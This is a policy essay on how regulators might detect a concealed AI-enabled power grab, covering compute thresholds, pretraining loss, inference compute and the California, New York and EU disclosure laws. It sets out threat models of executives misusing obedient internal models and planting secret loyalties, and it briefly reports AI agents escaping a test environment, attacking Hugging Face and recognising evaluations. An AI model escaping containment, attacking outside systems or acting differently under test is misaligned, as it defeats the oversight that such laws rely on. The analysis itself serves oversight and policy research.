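An observer who could work out from those sales ledgers and rental contracts how many operations a firm's chips had performed would still not know what the firm's best model could do. A model gives a plotter decisive capability if it is good enough, compared with what rivals and the government have, to overcome the people who would otherwise stop the plot. A training-compute threshold helps to find such a model only if the number of operations in a training run is a fair guide to the model's ability. It was a fair guide in 2023 but a poor one by the end of 2026, because at least one leading developer was advancing the frontier with runs below the usual threshold, and much of the gain in ability was coming from reinforcement learning and extra computation at inference.

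### Why lawmakers counted operations

The idea comes from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources that go into a neural network and how well it performs. Around 2020, researchers found that a language model's prediction error, called its loss, falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and compute. In its simplest form the relationship is

loss = A × (training operations)^−k

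where A and k are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. If k were 0.05, a run with ten times as many operations would have a loss about 11% lower, and another tenfold increase would cut it by a further 11%. A developer could therefore predict how well a very expensive model would do before paying for it.

Models with more training compute tended to do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats compute as a useful proxy for capability because of this link.

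President Biden's October 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. During those 16 months, a developer that crossed the threshold would have been using more training compute than any publicly known model had, which would have been a strong sign of new capability. California and New York later put the same figure in their own AI laws, as *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes.

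In January 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were assuming better AI would keep coming from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as reasoning at inference time.

### What Kaplan disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Until then, outsiders had to guess how much compute the newest models used, and public estimates had usually been too high. Kaplan attributes recent gains more to better algorithms than to bigger runs. 机器之心 reports that he also thinks a developer could do research at an unlimited pace and stay at the frontier without any single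 run above 10^26 operations.

Anthropic had been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, so the disclosure supports a position the company already held. It also means that most of Anthropic's released models fell below the existing threshold, which is supposed to identify dangerous models.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. The same post notes a clarification from Anthropic that the totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If they had covered pretraining alone, the real figures could have been much higher.

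Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, so the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 operations. He assumed for the sake of argument that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations and that methods have become about three times as efficient since then. Matching Fable 5 would then still take about 10^26 operations, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. If that is right, the most capable models still exceed the threshold, though only just.

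Nesov also explained why his earlier estimate for the Opus 4 series, about 3×10^26, was probably too high. He had inferred it from the cost of serving the models, and he now suspects that he assumed the wrong number format, overestimated how close the chips came to peak performance, and assumed too much training data for a model of that size. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic had used, and for how long, could still make the first two mistakes.

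These overestimates are less reassuring than they sound to an observer worried about a power grab. An observer who thinks a model took four times as much compute as it did will also think the developer's methods are a quarter as efficient as they are, and so will underestimate what the developer could do with its whole fleet.

### How quickly a fixed threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this gain at about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Davidson and colleagues used. They first had to measure ability on one scale, since most tests become too easy within a year or two. They took 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted the equation

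score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because C is on the same scale for every model, researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

At a sixfold yearly gain, the operations needed after *t* years to match a model that takes 10^26 today are

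10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

which gives about 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two. The 90-day run that needed 16,000 H100s in the earlier example would need about 450 in two years, and a site of roughly 0.6 megawatts. At the slower, threefold rate, the run would still take 1.1×10^25 operations after two years. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic wants, would therefore make up for about 15 months of progress at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one.

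This erosion helps someone planning to seize power less than it helps a terrorist group that wants a model with a particular dangerous skill. Anyone who matches today's best model in 2028 will face rivals and security services that have 2028's models. A plotter needs a lead over them, and efficiency improvements that everyone shares do not provide one.

At the sixfold annual rate of improvement, a company whose private methods were a year ahead of its rival's would get as much from 10^26 operations as the rival got from 6×10^26. A training-run report would not show this difference, however low the reporting threshold was.

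Fixed thresholds also have the opposite problem of catching more and more ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. It projects the world's total AI compute, assumes that a share goes to training, and divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

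| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 depending on investment and the number of competing companies. Both forecasts extrapolated from outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates overestimated other companies' compute as much as they did Anthropic's, or if developers keep choosing efficient runs over large ones, the true counts will be lower.

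A regulator could not closely examine each of 81 models. Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast for it stays at 14 to 16 models a year, few enough for serious scrutiny. A developer below the threshold could match the largest run only by getting the same result from less than a tenth of the compute. With training efficiency improving sixfold a year, that would take methods more than 15 months ahead of those used in the largest run.

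A moving threshold depends on knowing the size of the largest run. If a company had just finished the largest run in secret, the cut-off would be too low. That would do no harm, but the most important run would be missing from the list unless the company reported it. Both forecasts have the same limitation because they cover only publicly known models. Epoch AI also counts a pretrained model and its refined versions as one model, so a private version of a public model would not increase the total.

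### Pretraining loss as an alternative

If compute is a poor guide to capability because efficiency keeps changing, a regulator could measure the result of training instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 and published the figures for OpenAI's own models as a first step.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over a large sample of "held-out" text, which the model did not train on, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* were always 40%, the loss would be 0.92, and if it were always 50%, the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or 2.5 and 2 in these examples, and amounts to the number of equally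 likely options the model is choosing between.

Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training ever better predictors of this kind, so progress on prediction is what to track. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732.

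OpenAI could reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to the published models in which the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI used only a small held-out sample. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

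If the acceleration is real, a compute report would understate it. Loss is the better measure in this respect because it reflects better data and algorithms as well as more operations.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. He cites models with almost the same loss but very different abilities. In the table, Anthropic's index is its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The last column gives the capability scores that Ho and colleagues calculated a year earlier from published test results. Each company measured loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

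| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |

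Loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3. Ho and colleagues found that their scores predict fairly well how long a task a model can complete, and by their formula o3 could handle tasks about 15 times as long as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was the weaker model, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

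The two capability columns put all seven models in the same order. They are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's index uses the method Ho and colleagues developed, but their test results did not come from Anthropic's December article. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published figures the same way, concluding that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and so, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

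Loss is also easy to distort. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter "Z". It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a "Z", because it would give that text zero probability. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones are likely. Kaplan points out that customers do not pay for low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making its loss look worse. To make a general capability score look worse, the company has to degrade its product or lie.

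Even honest companies cannot directly compare their loss figures, because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln(*p*) adding up to 90 over the passage, a company that splits it into 100 tokens gets a loss of 0.9 per token, while one that splits it into 150 gets 0.6. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fix this with a shared test set, and they support limits on loss as one part of a wider scheme. They are more worried that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further refinement alone.

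Kaplan adds that limiting pretraining could push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four related models, a score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested.

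Loss has a more basic defect than any of these as a way to catch a plot, because only the company can measure it unless outsiders get access to the pretrained model. Chip suppliers and cloud providers have records that limit how far a company can misreport its compute, but they don't know a model's loss. Pachocki designed his proposal for companies that want to slow down together and need a common measure, whereas an executive with a secret project would report the loss of some other model.

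Outsiders learned how much stronger Anthropic's internal models were than its public ones because the company chose to publish the figures in December. Journalists had previously reported only that stronger internal models existed. Anthropic's charts include three models that it had not released, from August, September and November. The November model, which 机器之心 identifies as the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. That gap of 6.9 points is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

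### More capability without a new training run

A company can use more chips to get more out of a finished model, either by letting it reason longer about each problem or by running many copies at once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the use of reinforcement learning grew. The timing doesn't prove that either caused the speedup, and it doesn't separate what the models learned in training from what they gain by thinking for longer.

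Extra inference helps most when someone can check the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a way into a particular computer network each time it tries. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the attempts are unlikely to be fully independent and the real figure would be lower. But the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked, and can often throw away the failures. A plotter trying to persuade a general to join a coup, however, gets one try, and a failed approach may expose the plan. Large amounts of inference compute would therefore strengthen a bid for power more in hacking and weapons research than in recruiting allies.

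The quantities involved are far above any training threshold. If a company with OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 set aside 5% of it, or 87,000 H100-equivalents, for a year, those chips would perform

87,000 × 8×10^14 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2×10^27 operations.

That is 22 times the 10^26 threshold. If the company used all of it to run a model it had already reported, it would have no new training run to report.

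Successful alignment would not change the model's training compute, but it would make those operations more useful to a plotter, because obedient copies could check one another's work in place of staff who might talk.

Reinforcement learning on an existing model falls between training and use, and a compute threshold may count the operations it requires. But a company can refine a known model for a narrow purpose, such as finding flaws in military software, with far less compute than it would need to train a new frontier model. A test of general ability might show little difference between the refined model and the original.

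### What a firm's total compute still shows

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. A single training run uses a small part of that compute. Kumar and Manning assumed that 60% of the world's AI compute would go to something other than training released models in 2025 and 2026, rising to 70% in 2027 and 2028.

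Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about a 90-fold increase on an annual basis, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. An observer who watched only for training runs above 10^26 operations might have seen a company that seldom crossed that threshold, even though its spending showed that its means to do research and run models were growing rapidly.

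There is some theory behind this as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

with human and AI researchers both counting as labour. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli borrowed them from another author's model. Taken at face value, they mean that a company with a tenth of a rival's research compute would need about 6.6 times as much research labour to keep pace. If AI does most of the research, that labour needs chips too. A company with few chips would therefore find it hard to build a long lead in secret, even with very good people.

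Total compute is also a more stable measure than a fixed threshold. If everyone's methods become six times as efficient, a threshold of 10^26 covers a different class of model, but the companies stay in the same order. Private improvements can change that order, though Tadepalli's formula suggests that the companies best placed to make them are already near the top.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what a secret project inside a leading company could achieve. With 5% of the research compute and as much research labour as the rest of the company, it would progress at about 26% of the company's normal speed. With 5% of both, it would progress at 5% of normal speed. A plotter would get a better model far sooner by letting the company's researchers build the best one they can in the ordinary way, declaring whatever the law requires, and then using it in private, than by trying to beat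 it on a hidden slice of the company's chips. The company's total compute would be the same either way. Anthropic has begun to publish how its compute divides among different uses, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and that division is closer to what an investigator would need than the size of any training run.

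## What the law now makes firms disclose about internal use

Anthropic chose to publish how it divides its compute. California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not require this, and they require little other disclosure about models used only inside a company.

Suppose a large developer finishes a very capable model in December 2026 and uses it only internally. A few California officials should receive a confidential summary of the risks within about three months. The summary would not have to include the model's abilities, the number of chips running it or the names of the people instructing it. The public would see the company's general policy on such risks, plus whatever the company or its staff chose to reveal. EU officials might receive a similar policy or a detailed report on the model, depending on a disputed point of law.

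### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a frontier model that a company privately retrains for a new purpose still counts as one. But Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a company could build a leading model from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations, and it would then owe the state no report on that model.

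A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of its models. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys. The law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, so the developer doesn't have to publish this report for a model it keeps in-house.

For internal models, the developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from using them, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. Late amendments to the bill removed a requirement that companies publish these assessments, according to a California State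 Assembly committee analysis.

For anyone hoping to catch a power grab, the definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger problem than the secrecy. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
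- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An executive who directs an obedient model to hack military systems is supervising it, so the attack would probably not count under SB 53. The model has not evaded anyone's control either. Unless his plan involved one of the weapons the law lists, the company could send the state accurate quarterly summaries that never mentioned him. SB 53 is better suited to a world where alignment is hard and the danger is a model acting against its developer's wishes. If alignment succeeds, a company could truthfully report that this danger was small.

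The rules on reporting incidents have the same weakness. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which means death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company can do serious damage without meeting any of these conditions. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state thinks the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell short of the reporting threshold. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

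### New York

New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two states require identical frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The executive in the example would therefore fall outside New York's definition too.

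New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives officials more authority over the quarterly summaries than California's law does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive them, and a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies. California's clause on sharing covers reports from employees and about incidents but does not mention the summaries.

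New York will also require each large developer to file a statement identifying itself before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement at least every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded one only has to name owners of 50% or more. Neither state requires a company to say which people control its most capable model.

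The office can also write rules that require further reports if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. It could presumably use this power to ask for a list of internal models or information on compute allocation without a new law. But the Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it might never apply to a model that staff in San Francisco run on servers in Texas.

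### Europe and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Whether these rules apply to a model its developer never sells depends on how lawyers read several provisions together.

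Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act usually covers internal use. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Its rules on general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. But under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal model with access to tools and company servers would normally meet this description.

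The Act has two research exemptions. One covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and Kwon and Casper do not think it extends to speeding up the development of commercial models. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. They read this as covering work before any deployment, including internal deployment, so the exemption would end once the company started relying on the model.

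This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. On Kwon and Casper's reading, the answer would depend on whether the agents were already doing work for the company. The line is hard to draw because a company can test a model by giving it real work, and an executive with a private project would have a strong incentive to call it an evaluation.

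Whether an internal model counts as placed on the market also affects how much officials receive. Under the Code, a developer prepares a detailed Model Report when it places a model on the market. Charnock and colleagues note that this report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal systems, officials mainly receive a high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents. But they also argue that an internal model usually counts as placed on the market, which would mean the company owes a Model Report as well. If that broad reading is right, Europe may require companies to disclose more about internal models than either American state does.

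The Code also treats extra inference compute and access to new tools as possible reasons to reassess a model. In principle, a company that gave an existing model many more chips might have to update its report, even without training anything new. The developer decides whether the change is big enough.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
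| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Main duties apply above | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | The same, with a link to New York | 10^25 operations |
| Regular report on internal use | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | No fixed date; updates after material changes |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
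| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Means of checking reports | None in the law | None in the law, though the office can add reporting rules | Officials can request documents and evaluate models |

California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What officials must already know

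Kwon and Casper compared these laws in January 2026, together with a federal bill, and found three weaknesses in all of them.

Both states expect a developer to review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how long staff have used the model, how many use it, or how much the company relies on its work. Five people using a model around the clock for a private project might not count as extensive use in a company of several thousand.

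Companies also assess a model at fixed times while the model keeps changing. Anthropic's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, so a single quarter could include two of them. Between one quarterly summary and the next, the 5% of OpenAI's estimated fleet in the earlier example could perform about 5.4×10^26 operations, more than five times the American threshold for a training run. The state laws let each company set its own criteria for when a change to a model requires new disclosures, so a long series of small changes might never meet them.

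The last weakness is that officials must already know what to ask for. The clearest example is the federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than either state can obtain. But the department would first have to know that the company had built such a system. The bill's main penalty, a ban on deploying models that do not comply, would have no effect on a company that never released a model.

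A list of who owns or rents large numbers of chips would help officials find such a company, but it would not show the company's internal models or who uses them.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 review of SB 53. They call the law a critical first step and describe it as a way to produce evidence while nobody knows enough to write detailed rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies verify their claims. The law has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build up its ability to evaluate models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

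The first two of those recommendations address much the same weaknesses that Kwon and Casper identified as the law took effect. SB 53 requires statements from companies and penalises false ones, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or see the data behind a summary, so for now the state mostly has to trust what companies report. Some of the review's contributors have since taken jobs with organisations the law concerns, including one at the Office of Emergency Services and one at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

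John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that SB 53 provides some transparency and holds companies to their own commitments, but argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough. ARI has the better argument when the threat is a power grab by a company's own leaders, because published commitments constrain those leaders only if somebody can find out that they have broken them.

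### Which employees the law protects

If a chief executive were using an internal model for his own purposes, an employee would be the person most likely to notice. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the company's chips might be the first to spot the private project but might not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects, and the Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among those amendments.

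California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that their employer has broken the law. That helps if the executive has committed a crime, but planting a secret loyalty in a model might not be a crime. A covered employee can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public without pointing to a broken law, if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The narrow definition of catastrophic risk applies here too, though for whistleblowers it includes dangers from models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

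Weaker protection could have a large effect on whether a plot stays secret. Suppose 50 people know something about it, 10 are covered and have the 5% chance of exposing it assumed earlier, and the other 40 are more afraid and have a 2% chance each. The group would keep the secret with a probability of

0.95^10 × 0.98^40 ≈ 27%,

compared with about 8% if all 50 had the 5% chance. These figures are as illustrative as the earlier ones, and many uncovered employees may not know or care how the law classifies them.

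The law gives fairly strong protection to the employees it does cover. A company may not use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and it may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share what comes through it with their officers and directors every quarter. The company does not have to share an allegation with the officer or director it accuses. This is a sensible precaution against a plotting executive, though the executive's allies on the board could still see the allegation.

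The list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so a covered employee who went to METR instead of the attorney general could not rely on this part of SB 53. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals was partly about how one researcher communicated with METR. New York's Act contains no whistleblower protection.

### How outsiders learned about unreleased models

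The public has learned almost everything it knows about powerful internal models from sources other than the disclosures required by these laws. California officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries, but the law is designed to keep anyone else from finding out.

Anthropic itself announced its model Claude Mythos but limited who could use it. Charnock and colleagues collect the company's disclosures, which include detailed test results and a reported large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic also said that staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour period of testing for misaligned behaviour, and that they reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. An outsider could learn a good deal from this about how fast the company was automating its own work, but no law required Anthropic to publish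 the productivity figure.

Securities law produced a different kind of disclosure. In an amended filing in November 2026, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Directors sign these filings and can be liable if the filings mislead investors, so they have a personal reason to be careful. That makes the filings a useful extra source, but they cover what would affect the value of the shares. A takeover plan by one executive might not appear, because the people drafting the filing would not know about it. Companies that stay private don't make these filings.

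People inside the companies gave Mills the most alarming account, saying that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Fewer of them might have spoken to a reporter if the models had followed instructions.

Hugging Face could have reported the attack on it if OpenAI had not. If a company used a model only for planning or persuasion, there would be no such victim to report it until the company acted. Legal duties to disclose would be most valuable in that case, but existing ones are weakest there.

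### Proposals and the objections to them

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed list of what companies should add. Their definition of an internally deployed model is wider than Kwon and Casper's. It covers any model doing work that shapes the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Someone plotting a power grab therefore could not avoid reporting a model by releasing a weaker version of it to the public.

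The proposal divides the disclosures into capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. Companies would say which tasks internal models perform, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also list forbidden uses, such as unsupervised access to chips, and give the number and seniority of employees who can use the models. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

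Because companies may resist the full list, Charnock and colleagues pick out four items with the greatest benefit for the least burden:

- which worrying model behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond;
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- which safety measures protect the internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

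The last of these would help against secret loyalties, since a plotter needs to change the training without anyone noticing. But the short list omits who has access, the item most directly relevant to a power grab. It belongs there if misuse by leaders is among the risks. Disclosing the approximate number of users and their seniority would reveal very little to competitors, and a sudden fall from several hundred users to five would be a good reason to ask questions.

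ARI published its own framework in October 2026, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is meant to give the federal government a closer view of that work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. Like Patel's proposed 90-day rule, it would not cover an executive who used a finished model for hacking or political manipulation.

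Kwon and Casper suggest changing what triggers the duties. The law could apply whenever a model does important work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls it. This fits the danger well, but officials would have to rely on the company for the facts. Alternatively, the duties could begin once a model had used a set amount of inference compute. Officials could check that more easily, and they could use chip records to monitor internal use as well as training. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the private project with 5% of OpenAI's fleet would reach it in about 17 days. Every popular internal model would reach it too, so the trigger would start the reporting but would not show which project was the plot.

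Companies object that fuller reports would give away trade secrets. Compute allocation can reveal a research strategy, and the relationship between an internal and a public model can reveal a new training run long before release. A description of how staff use the models could give competitors new ideas. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing short summaries, delaying some details, and sending the rest to regulators or to trusted evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

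The security objection is harder to answer. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help a hacker or a misaligned model avoid being caught. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, from the safeguards that catch violations, which it should share only through secure channels. Officials would need secure facilities and expert staff to handle confidential reports, which could still leak. Kwon and Casper acknowledge this risk but point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators have managed similar problems.

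Disclosure could also discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, because they would have to publish whatever they found. Charnock and colleagues warn of this and suggest confidential reviews as a partial remedy. This drawback is serious if alignment is hard, because a company's own tests may be the first to find a problem. An executive plotting a power grab would not want the company examined even if nothing had to be disclosed.

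Honest companies can reasonably make both secrecy arguments, but a dishonest one could redact the important part and call it a trade secret. As a modest defence, SB 53 requires a company that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the full version with the public one. But the rule covers only documents the company has to publish, not the confidential summaries of internal use.

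## Can outsiders verify what a firm does with its compute?

Outsiders can use information from suppliers, utilities and satellite pictures to estimate how many chips a company has, without relying on the company's own account. These sources don't show how many of the chips served customers last week and how many were used for a project for the chief executive. Only the company's own systems hold that information, so outsiders need either the company's figures and a way to test them, or a position inside the company.

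### From counting chips to accounting for them

An accountant who knows what a firm spent last year still has to find out what it bought, and an observer who has counted a firm's chips is in much the same position. In two weeks a fleet of a million H100-equivalents provides

1,000,000 × 24 × 14 = 336 million chip-hours.

A full account would match every chip-hour to a job, a model and a person. The total number of chip-hours is useful because it limits how a company can lie. If suppliers' records confirm a total of 336 million, a company that leaves a private project out of its accounts has to add that project's hours to some other entry, and an auditor can test that entry.

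Training-run reports cover only a small part of this total. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates about 12% for the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo video models. Only an account of how a firm uses its compute would show the rest of the research compute and everything finished models do inside the company.

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). This is true of how much compute a firm uses, but what the firm uses it for is much harder to verify because the evidence comes from software that the firm runs.

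### What Anthropic published in September

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements of its own AI development, along with its methods, so that other companies could report the same things. Days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to slow down together.

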